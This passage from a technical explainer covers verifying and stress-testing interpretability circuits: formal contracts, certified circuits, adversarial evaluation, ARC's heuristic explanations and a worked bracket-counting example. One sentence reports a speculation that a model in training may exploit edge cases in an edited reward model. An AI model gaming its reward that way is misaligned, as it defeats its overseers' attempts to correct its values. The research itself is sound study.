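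This calculation ignores any connection between a token's score and its value. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, shows how to include it when the query is fixed. In the quotation circuit, the head's average falls below a number λ exactly when

Σᵢ exp(g·dᵢ)·(cᵢ − λ) < 0.

If the query is constant, so is g, and each term depends on only one token. If the tokens can vary independently, we can minimise each term separately and add the minima. The worst case is the λ at which this sum is zero.

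In an invented example, suppose the opening mark in a 20-token prompt has a score g·d between 6 and 7 and a value c between 2.5 and 3.5. Every other token has a score between 0 and 1 and a value between −0.5 and 0.5. For λ = 2, the mark's term is at least e⁶ × 0.5, or about 202, and the other 19 terms add up to at least −129. The sum is therefore positive, so the average can't fall below 2. Repeating this with other values of λ gives the exact minimum, which is about 2.16.

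Ataei proves that the problem becomes NP-hard when the query varies as well, even with two tokens, if each token is a vector that varies in a box. On GPT-2, Ataei's approximate bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of standard verifiers. The query in the quotation circuit is a single number that barely changes on real text, so an analyst could split its range into short intervals and bound the output for each.

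### Proving that a circuit agrees with its network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier while searching for the circuit. Their postcondition is that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output. They write f_G for the network, f_C for the circuit and α for the activations outside the circuit, and define two properties.

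A circuit is input-robust if it agrees with the network throughout a region of inputs while α stays fixed, for example at zero:

|f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region.

A circuit is patching-robust if it agrees with the network on a chosen input x, whatever activations the rest of the network takes from the region:

|f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every α that some z in the region produces.

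Input-robustness resembles a contract for the circuit alone. Patching-robustness is a step towards a contract for the circuit inside the network, because it lets the rest of the network vary.

Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the circuit and the full network into one. For input-robustness, they give both halves the same input and check whether the outputs can differ by more than δ. For patching-robustness, the full network runs on z and the other half runs on x, and extra connections copy the full network's activations into the parts of the other half that lie outside the circuit. A version with three copies tests both properties at once.

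The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time, beginning with the last layers. It removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still has the required property. Each circuit is for three images that the network handles well, and the region lets every pixel of each image change by up to a radius ε. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues also ran what they call the sampling-based method, which uses the same search but checks agreement only on the three images themselves. All the networks use ReLU.

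| Task | Components in network | Radius ε | Sampling-based circuit: size | Sampling-based circuits that proved input-robust | Certified circuit: size | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
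| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampling-based method took less than half a second per circuit. Its circuits were slightly smaller, but most of them exceeded the tolerance somewhere in the region. The comparison is a little unfair, since a search that uses only three images doesn't select for circuits that also work on their neighbours. A stronger baseline would have sampled many points from the region.

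The certified circuits grow quickly as the region gets larger. At a radius of 0.05, the average certified circuit for digits has 28.8 of the 34 neurons. A circuit containing every neuron would always match the network, so the proof is less informative as the circuit approaches the size of the network.

Hadad and colleagues compared the patching-robustness of certified circuits with that of circuits found by setting the activations outside the circuit to zero or to their averages. Between 33 and 63 percent of the latter were patching-robust, depending on the task. These figures exclude checks that timed out, as 31 percent did for the photographs. The certified circuits for photographs took 90 minutes each and kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, which left nearly as much to interpret as the full network.

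Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component that it can't lose without breaking the agreement. A locally minimal circuit can't lose any single component, although it might still be able to lose two at once if they cancel each other. A subset-minimal circuit can't lose any group of components, and a cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest possible. Their one-pass search guarantees subset-minimality only if adding components never breaks the agreement. They prove that it never does for circuits with both kinds of robustness, provided that the patching region contains the input region and that any mixture of two reachable sets of activations is also reachable. Real activations rarely satisfy that last condition, as the earlier disc example showed.

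These proofs certify that the circuit agrees with the full network in small regions around chosen images. They don't show that the network is right, and a faithful circuit may repeat its errors. For the classifiers, the main experiments compare only the score of the correct class, so the circuit and the network could still predict different classes. Hadad and colleagues tried another postcondition for digits, which requires the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Under this condition, 73 percent of the sampling-based circuits were robust, compared with 19 percent under the earlier one.

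### Regions of activations in a language model

Text has no direct equivalent of pixel regions, but the same encoding works with activations as the inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies it to GPT-2, but to replacement networks rather than circuits. Researchers train a replacement network to imitate part of a model using features that are easier to interpret. One kind, the transcoder, imitates an MLP layer. For each layer, Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to check how far the transcoder's output can be from the real MLP's when both receive the same activations.

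Their precondition is a region around the activations that a sentence and its paraphrases produce. For sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, they proved a maximum error below 1 per coordinate in layer 1, but the proven bound grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger actual errors there, so the growth isn't just due to loose bounds. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bounds in the training objective lowered its certified error by about 90 percent.

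These are proved statements about activations inside a real language model, which is close to what a circuit contract requires. But no verifier could propagate the set of paraphrases through all the earlier layers, so Ladner and Althoff built each region from activations they had computed. The proof covers every point in the region, but other permitted text may produce activations outside it.

### Stability when the dataset changes

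A proof applies to a fixed list of nodes and edges, which depends on the prompts or images used to find the circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) certify that small changes to this dataset would leave the list the same. They delete each example with probability p, run an existing circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component belongs to the certified circuit if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, with an allowance for sampling error.

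With 99.9 percent confidence, the certified circuit then stays the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For images, they mostly use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1, so the default guarantee covers a change to one example. Larger datasets allow more deletion, and the largest radius they report is 59.

The certified circuits were often smaller than ordinary ones. On a GPT-2 task of identifying who receives an object, the certified circuit used 13 percent of the edges, compared with 30 percent for the ordinary circuit. Both answered every test prompt correctly. On ImageNet photographs, certified circuits were right 95 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for ordinary circuits and 78 percent for the whole network.

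A circuit can score higher than its network because Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that answered "African crocodile" to every image would score 100 percent on crocodiles. On one set of difficult photographs, the network scored 7 percent and the certified circuits 94 percent, so the circuits can't be describing what the network does with most of those images.

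Stability alone doesn't make a circuit correct either, since a method that returned the same components for every dataset would be perfectly stable. But an analyst can use the certificate to choose which components to write a contract for. If replacing one prompt changes the circuit, a contract for it probably describes something peculiar to that dataset.

### Catching a vacuous contract

In one of the experiments that required both kinds of robustness, Hadad and colleagues' search removed every component and returned an empty circuit. They report that the property held vacuously, and they excluded the case. This can happen under their definitions because, when the circuit is empty, all the activations come from a second image that differs from the first by at most 0.012 per pixel. Those activations alone determine the circuit's output, which agrees with the full network's output whenever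 the network's score changes by less than the tolerance within that small region.

This also suggests that patching from a small region is a weak test. For digits, certified patching-robust circuits grew from 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 23.2 at 0.05. A circuit that is patching-robust only at a small radius may depend on activations outside the circuit that already contain most of the answer.

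Ladner and Althoff measure how many of a replacement network's most active features stay the same when someone paraphrases the sentence. This is another test that a network can pass trivially, because a replacement network whose most active features never changed would get a perfect score, whatever the model was doing.

One way to check a circuit's contract is to measure its coverage on held-out data, meaning prompts that weren't used to choose the circuit or its ranges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) separates its inputs this way for circuits on six language-model tasks. Coverage should also be broken down by kind of prompt. If a contract covers 99 percent of 900 short prompts but only 20 percent of 100 long ones, its overall coverage is still 91 percent, although it is nearly useless for long prompts.

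The margin of the postcondition needs a similar check. The analyst can look for the highest lower bound on y that the verifier can prove, rather than only testing whether y can fall below 1, and compare that bound with recorded outputs. In the earlier example where the recorded points lie between (2, 0) and (4, 3), y ranges from 1 to 3. The guaranteed minimum of 1 is therefore as high as it can be, but the guaranteed maximum of 7 is more than twice the largest recorded value. Some slack is still useful. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a contract with no margin could fail in practice.

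Finally, the analyst can alter the circuit's weights and run the proof again, much as programmers insert bugs to check whether their tests fail. If a contract stays true after serious damage to the circuit, it guarantees little about what the circuit does. The table shows three changes to the two-input circuit. The first two contracts use the precondition from the start of this section, and the last one adds the guarantee for inputs on which the circuit should be off.

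| Circuit | y ≥ 1 | 1 ≤ y ≤ 7 | 1 ≤ y ≤ 7, and y = −1 whenever a ≤ b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | True | True | True |
| Multiplier −2 instead of 2 | False | False | False |
| Multiplier 3 instead of 2 | True | False | False |
| Connection from b removed | True | True | False |

Without b, the circuit in the last row computes 2·ReLU(a) − 1, which lies between 3 and 7 for every a from 2 to 4. The contract in the middle column therefore still holds, even though the circuit no longer makes the comparison it exists for. The longer contract fails because at a = 2 and b = 3 the output is 3 instead of −1.

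Some altered circuits may still satisfy the contract, but if it remains true after the analyst deletes an edge, the analyst should be able to explain why the edge doesn't matter.

A circuit can pass all these checks and still misrepresent the network. The 30-node circuit that pruning found for a nonsense rule about pronouns could pass them with a precise, well-covered contract that fails whenever someone damages the circuit. The problem would show up only when comparing the circuit with the full network.

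### Looking for the worst inputs

For large models, such comparisons have mostly relied on averages. An early challenge to this practice came from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, who looked for the inputs on which three well-known circuits differed most from their models. All three belong to small language models:

- The indirect-object circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to" with the name "Mary".
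- The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a number above 41.
- The docstring circuit predicts the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function.

One evaluation used 1,000 prompts for each task and filled in the activations outside the circuit from 1,000 other prompts, giving a million pairs. For each pair, it measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions, which is zero only if the two are identical. The indirect-object circuit averaged 5.2, but its worst case was 14.6. The average and worst case were 3.9 and 12.1 for the docstring circuit, and 2.1 and 5.3 for the greater-than circuit.

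The worst inputs were ordinary sentences. The indirect-object circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso hypothesize that romantic contexts may activate parts of the model outside the circuit. In seven of the ten worst cases for the docstring circuit, the activations outside the circuit came from the same prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file", although the function it was completing had no such parameter. The greater-than circuit did better, and its top prediction matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

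Their test is harsher than the circuits' original tests because they filled in activations more freely, for example from sentences about different objects and places. They searched by sampling, so worse inputs may exist. They calculate that 1,282 independent samples are enough for an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95 percent confidence, and that a bound on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9 percent confidence takes about 31,000. Without further assumptions, no number of samples gives such a bound on the maximum, so a contract needs a proof.

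*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats the warning that averages can hide failures on individual inputs. It adds that many evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of the chosen components, including ones the circuit doesn't list, which can make a circuit look better than it is.

Other researchers think a fully adversarial test is too strict. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) considers a network with more circuits than neurons, in which the inactive circuits each contribute a little noise. Suppose 16 of them add 0.02 to a channel and 16 subtract 0.02, so the noise cancels. An adversary who switches off only the 16 that subtract would leave an error of 0.32, even if the explanation of the active circuit is right. The paper suggests looking instead for one set of ablations that does damage across many inputs, so that the adversary can't tune its choice to the noise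 on a single input.

A contract for the circuit in place has to cover only the activations outside the circuit that can occur. It doesn't have to allow for such an attack, because nobody switches off parts of the network in normal use. But if the analyst describes the outside activations with a separate range for each component, the proof must again assume that all the errors point the same way.

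### Proofs and heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, argues that this problem makes proofs unworkable for large networks. Its example is a pair of curve-detecting neurons in an image network, where the earlier neuron feeds the later one. The weights between them make it look obvious that the later neuron will respond when the earlier one does.

A proof of this would have to account for every other input to the later neuron. Suppose the early neuron adds 2 to the later one's input when it detects a curve. If the network also contains an "anti-curve detector" that subtracts 2, the later neuron stays inactive. If the precondition mentions only the early neuron, the contract must hold for every allowed value of the other inputs, so the analyst must prove that no combination of them cancels the signal. In a large network, many small interactions need such a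 proof, and their worst-case bounds add up, as they did in the compact proofs of a small transformer's accuracy.

Interpretability researchers usually assume that there is no anti-curve detector unless someone finds one. ARC wants to make this kind of reasoning precise, and calls the result a heuristic explanation. It estimates what a network typically does by treating the network's parts as unrelated except where someone has pointed out a connection. People reason the same way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation is open to revision, so the estimate changes if someone later finds an anti-curve detector.

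ARC also proposes scoring such explanations by a method it calls surprise accounting. The score is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the bits of surprise that remain once one accepts it. ARC's example is a logical circuit with eight inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output carries 1 bit of surprise, like a coin flip, so the total is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and reduces the total to about 107. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other half. Explaining the outputs this way takes 23 bits in all and leaves no surprise. This last explanation is also a proof, but an explanation can score well without being one.

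For the small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, ARC's heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did. This is an advantage for estimating how a network behaves on typical inputs.

The main objection is that inputs aren't always typical. If a circuit fails on one ordinary prompt in a million, most users will never notice, but someone who finds a failing prompt can use it repeatedly. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that adversarial attacks and evolutionary pressure can both find and exploit edge cases. They speculate that if someone edits a reward model, which scores another model's behaviour during training, to bring it closer to human values, the model in training may find situations where the edit doesn't work.

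ARC hopes to adapt heuristic explanations to rare events by concentrating them on the cases where a failure is most likely. This could give good estimates of the probability of failures too rare to find by sampling. But that probability is defined over some distribution of inputs, and an attacker doesn't draw prompts from it.

Limiting outside contributions in the precondition can sometimes remove the need to prove that no anti-curve detector exists. If everything except the early neuron lowers the later neuron's input by at most 0.5 in total, that input is at least 1.5 whenever the early neuron adds 2. The proof is one line of arithmetic, and a monitor can check the limit by subtracting the early neuron's contribution from the later neuron's total input. How often real images satisfy the precondition still has to be measured.

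## A worked contract for a circuit that counts brackets

The bracket-counting circuit in Gao and colleagues' model is good for trying the whole procedure because its mechanism is simple and it fails in two known ways. A real contract would need numbers from the model's weights. The two contracts here use invented numbers, but they still show how a contract can be true and miss the failures that matter.

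### The mechanism

The task is to close a list of numbers in Python code. A flat list, such as `[5, 3`, needs one closing bracket, and a nested list, such as `[ [5, 3`, needs two. The double closing bracket is a single token, so the model chooses between two next tokens. Every row of a nested list except the last normally ends with another token that combines a closing bracket with a comma, so a plain closing bracket is rarely the right choice inside a nested list.

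Gao and colleagues describe three steps:

1. **Marking.** The embedding of an opening bracket writes to residual channels 759, 826 and 1711.
2. **Counting.** In layer 2, attention head 125 adds these three channels together in one value channel, which is active at every opening bracket. The head's query is nearly zero and its keys are constant, so it attends about equally to all the tokens so far. It therefore averages the marks over the context, and it writes the average to channel 1249.
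3. **Thresholding.** In layer 4, head 80 uses channel 1249 as its query. When the query is small, a strong attention sink takes nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. In a nested list the query is large enough to overcome the sink, and the head writes a positive value to channel 1079, which favours the double bracket.

They spent about a day of a researcher's time on each circuit they interpreted and are "reasonably confident" that this account holds for prompts from the task.

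The circuit uses six channels, with 283 edges to the rest of the network. The published diagram counts 7 nodes and 4 edges, so a contract would need its own list of nodes and edges. Neither count includes 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges. Adding these to the 283 gives 1,500 edges, compared with 41 for the quotation circuit. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without data from the task.

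The omitted layer 3 channels amplify the count. One head there repeats the work of head 125, and another copies what head 125 wrote to channel 1249. The layer 7 neurons read channel 1079 and help turn it into a score for the double bracket. The pruned circuit performs worse without them, but scaling up head 80's write compensates. In the unpruned model, zeroing the layer 7 MLP's contribution raised the loss by 0.000269 nats per token, while replacing it with a linear function raised it by only 0.000058. A contract needs to include these neurons if it covers the predicted token, but not if it ends at channel 1079.

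Most of the 283 outside edges would probably be hard to explain individually. Even at the rate of 17 to 35 percent reported in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, only about 50 to 100 of them would have a short description.

### An idealised version

This example uses an idealised model of the circuit with invented numbers. Each opening bracket has a value of 1, and every other token has a value of 0. If the context has n tokens, of which k are opening brackets, head 125 writes x = k/n. Head 80 treats the list as nested when x is above 0.05.

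With no other brackets in the context, a flat list has k = 1 and a nested list has k = 2. The circuit gets the flat list right if 1/n is at most 0.05, which requires n to be at least 20, and the nested list right if 2/n is above 0.05, which requires n to be below 40. It therefore gets both right only when the context has 20 to 39 tokens.

| Text | k | n | x | Circuit's answer | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
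| Flat list | 1 | 30 | 0.033 | Flat | Yes |
| Nested list | 2 | 30 | 0.067 | Nested | Yes |
| Nested list in a longer context | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | Flat | No |
| Flat list after one stray bracket | 2 | 30 | 0.067 | Nested | No |
| Nested list after one stray bracket | 3 | 50 | 0.06 | Nested | Yes, by luck |

In the last row, the stray bracket adds about as much as the longer context takes away, so two problems cancel.

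Changing the threshold shifts the range of workable lengths but doesn't remove the limit. At a threshold of 0.02, for example, the circuit handles both kinds of list from 50 to 99 tokens. A flat list in 25 tokens and a nested list in 50 tokens both give x = 0.04, so no component that reads only channel 1249 can distinguish them. The contract therefore has to restrict the text in some way.

This model uses attention sinks, so head 125 may have one too. If every token's score is zero and the sink's score is z₀, the head writes k/(n + S), where S = exp(z₀), so the sink acts like S extra tokens without brackets. With S = 20 and a threshold of 0.025, the circuit handles both kinds of list from 20 to 59 tokens. The same threshold without the sink would give a range of 40 to 79 tokens.

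The length n covers the whole context, including any code before the list, so a short list at the end of a long file has the same problem as a long list. The count k includes opening brackets that have since been closed, because the described mechanism subtracts nothing for a closing bracket. A flat list that follows two finished lists therefore has k = 3, and an expression such as `names[0]` adds 1.

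Conversely, a nested list with short rows may never be too long. If each row has five numbers and every number and comma is one token, an opening bracket appears about every 11 tokens, and x stays near 0.09 however many rows there are. These are predictions of the idealised version, and the real model may behave differently.

### The two failures in the real model

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of failure from their understanding of the circuit, then produced them. For the first, they gave the unpruned model increasingly long nested lists, up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the activation on channel 1249 fell, and the probability of the double bracket fell with it, until the single bracket became more likely. This failure corresponds to the 50-token nested list in the table.

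For the second, they put a stray opening bracket in a comment before a flat list. The diagram by Gao and colleagues gives this example:

```
# Don't get distracted: [
values = [5, 3, 11, 3, 12
```

The model closed the list with a double bracket, as the idealised circuit does in the fourth row.

These results are better evidence for the mechanism than the pruned circuit's low task loss. A circuit that was only an artifact of pruning, like the one for the nonsense pronoun task, would be unlikely to predict new mistakes that the unpruned model then makes.

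The match is only qualitative, though. In the plot of the long-list experiment, layer 2's write to channel 1249 is roughly between 0.1 and 0.275. The model presumably switches to the wrong bracket somewhere in that range, rather than at the invented threshold of 0.05. The real marks may not have size 1 either.

Gao and colleagues report that dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists, and they take this as a sign that the failure isn't peculiar to weight-sparse models. They give no error rates or list lengths for the dense models, and there is no corresponding dense-model result for stray brackets. Dense models may also average bracket marks over the context, but they could fail on long lists for other reasons. A contract for the sparse circuit therefore can't be carried over to a dense model.

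### A contract for the thresholding head

The simplest contract starts at channel 1249 and ends at head 80's write to channel 1079, here called y. It needs a slightly more realistic head than the hard threshold at 0.05, because softmax attention changes continuously. Suppose that every token's score is 1000x, every value is 1 and the sink's score is 50 + ln 30, or about 53.4. The write is then the share of attention that doesn't go to the sink:

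y = 1 / (1 + (30/n)·exp(50 − 1000x)).

In a 30-token context, y is 0.5 at x = 0.05 and changes quickly on either side. The precondition therefore needs two bands with a gap between them:

| Precondition, for n from 1 to 256 | Postcondition | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 0.04 | y at most 0.01 | Use a single bracket |
| x from 0.06 to 0.1 | y at least 0.99 | Use a double bracket |

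Because y rises with both x and n, we only need to check the worst case in each band. In the lower band, this is x = 0.04 with 256 tokens, where y is about 0.0004. In the upper band, it is x = 0.06 with a single token, where y is about 0.9986. Both guarantees therefore hold throughout their bands.

A narrower gap between the bands, from 0.045 to 0.055, would cover more inputs, but it would break the contract's first guarantee because y is about 0.054 at x = 0.045 with 256 tokens.

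The model gets two inputs wrong even though both satisfy the precondition and the postcondition. For the nested list in a 50-token context, x is 0.04, which is in the lower band, y is below 0.0001, and the model outputs a single bracket. For the flat list after a stray bracket, x is 0.067, which is in the upper band, y is almost exactly 1, and the model closes the list twice.

The contract is true, and it could be useful to a component that reads channel 1079 and needs a value near 0 or 1. But it doesn't establish that the model closes lists correctly, because its precondition admits reachable activations outside the intended set. High coverage wouldn't help, because text without opening brackets gives x = 0. The contract might therefore cover nearly all Python code and still guarantee little about nested lists.

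A monitor that checks the two bands would be unreliable on nested lists. Below 20 tokens, x is above 0.1 and the monitor warns, although the model is right. From 20 to 33 tokens, x is in the upper band and the model is still right. From 34 to 49 tokens, x is in the gap and the monitor warns. From 50 tokens on, x is in the lower band and the warnings stop, although the model is always wrong.

This contract covers little of the circuit, because it begins after the brackets have been counted. It remains true even if someone deletes head 125, which leaves nothing to count the brackets. Removing the sink does break the first guarantee, because all the attention then goes to the tokens and y is always 1.

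### A contract for the whole circuit

A contract about closing lists has to start from the text. In the idealised version, x = k/n. A flat list falls in the lower band if the context has at least 25 tokens, and a nested list falls in the upper band if the context has between 20 and 33. Both conditions hold from 25 to 33 tokens, which suggests the following contract:

- **Precondition.** The context has 25 to 33 tokens and ends inside an open list, at a point where the list should close. It contains no opening brackets except those of the list itself, of which there is one if the list is flat and two if it is nested.
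- **Postcondition.** y is at most 0.01 if the list is flat and at least 0.99 if it is nested.

The proof first bounds x. For these lengths, x is between 0.030 and 0.04 for a flat list and between 0.061 and 0.08 for a nested list. Each range lies inside the correct band, so the rest of the proof follows from the contract for head 80.

The gap between the bands reduces the workable range from 20–39 tokens to 25–33. Some of this loss is avoidable, because the narrower gap from 0.045 to 0.055 is safe with a short context and lets the contract hold from 23 to 36 tokens.

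The next table compares the two contracts, using the original gap.

| Context | Contract for head 80 | Contract for the whole circuit | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list, 30 tokens | Applies and holds | Applies and holds | Right |
| Nested list, 30 tokens | Applies and holds | Applies and holds | Right |
| Nested list, 36 tokens | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Right |
| Nested list, 50 tokens | Applies and holds | Doesn't apply | Wrong |
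| Flat list after a stray bracket, 30 tokens | Applies and holds | Doesn't apply | Wrong |

The second contract excludes both failures, but it applies to very few prompts, because only nine of the 256 possible context lengths qualify and many Python programs contain another opening bracket well before the list. When a prompt doesn't meet the precondition, the formula still keeps y between 0 and 1, which limits the effect on other circuits. An analyst would have to decide whether to add a fallback.

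A better precondition restricts k/n, the share of tokens that are opening brackets, instead of limiting the length and the stray brackets separately. In any context of up to 256 tokens, the guarantee holds for a flat list whenever k/n is at most 0.04, and for a nested list whenever k/n is between 0.06 and 0.1. This precondition admits every context the first version did and many more. For example, it admits a flat list after one stray bracket in a 60-token context, where k/n is 0.033, and a long nested list with five numbers per row, as long as k/n stays near 0.09.

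Checking this precondition requires working out whether the list is nested, so the contract is more useful as a description of when the circuit works than as a runtime check.

Both versions assume that only head 125 writes to channel 1249. In the full network, x becomes k/n + u, where u is the sum of all other writes to that channel. If |u| is at most 0.0025, the contract with separate limits holds only for inputs of 27 to 32 tokens. Layer 3 would easily exceed that bound because it amplifies the count.

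The analyst should therefore treat the predictable part of layer 3's write as signal. If layer 3 always added half of what head 125 wrote, plus a small remainder, x would be 1.5k/n plus that remainder. The bands for k/n would shift accordingly, and only the remainder would count towards the budget.

### Replacing the invented numbers

Anyone can measure the real values, because OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* provides the weights of the model in which the researchers studied bracket counting, which has about 0.4 billion parameters. The table lists what an analyst would need from the model.

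| Assumption in the idealised version | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Opening brackets leave a mark of 1, and other tokens leave 0 | Channel 12 of head 125's values at every kind of token |
| Head 125 attends equally to n tokens | Its sink score, and how much its query and keys vary |
| Nothing else writes to channel 1249 | Layer 3's write as a multiple of layer 2's, and the range of everything left over |
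| Head 80 reads x directly | The normalisation scale in layer 4, and when the cut-off for small activations zeroes channel 1249 |
| Scores are 1000x, and the sink's score is 53.4 | Head 80's query weights, keys and sink score |
| Head 80's values are all 1 | Its values at each token, and its output weight to channel 1079 |
| A y near 1 produces a double bracket | How large the write to channel 1079 must be for the double bracket to win, given everything else that affects the two scores |

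Small errors in the first row can matter a lot because the circuit averages over many tokens. If each ordinary token left a mark of 0.01, a flat list in a 30-token context would give x = 0.043 instead of 0.033. This value is inside the gap, so the contract for head 80 would no longer apply. The analyst also has to check whether any token combines an opening bracket with another character, since its embedding could leave a mark of a different size.

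Some of these quantities, such as the weights and the sink scores, are constants that the analyst can read off exactly. Others vary with the text, and their recorded ranges are assumptions unless someone proves them.

The analyst should take all measurements in the unpruned model. Gao and colleagues rescaled the pruned circuit's writes to channels 1249 and 1079 to compensate for the removed components, so those values differ from the ones in the unpruned model.

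The replication *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives another reason. Its author ranked the nodes in each full model by how much the task loss rose when each was ablated alone. All the circuits the author checked lacked many of the top-ranked nodes. The activations of these missing nodes often looked uninterpretable, and the author suspects that the nodes act much like constant offsets, keeping the other activations in their usual range. An explanation of the bracket circuit could omit such nodes, and they could still shift x out of a band.

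Once the analyst has measured the marks, scales and sink scores, the contract's formula gives the list length at which the model should switch from the double bracket to the single one. The long-list experiment can then test that prediction. If the unpruned model switches at a very different length, the formula is missing something, and the first places to look are the layer 3 channels and layer 7 neurons that the published description leaves out.
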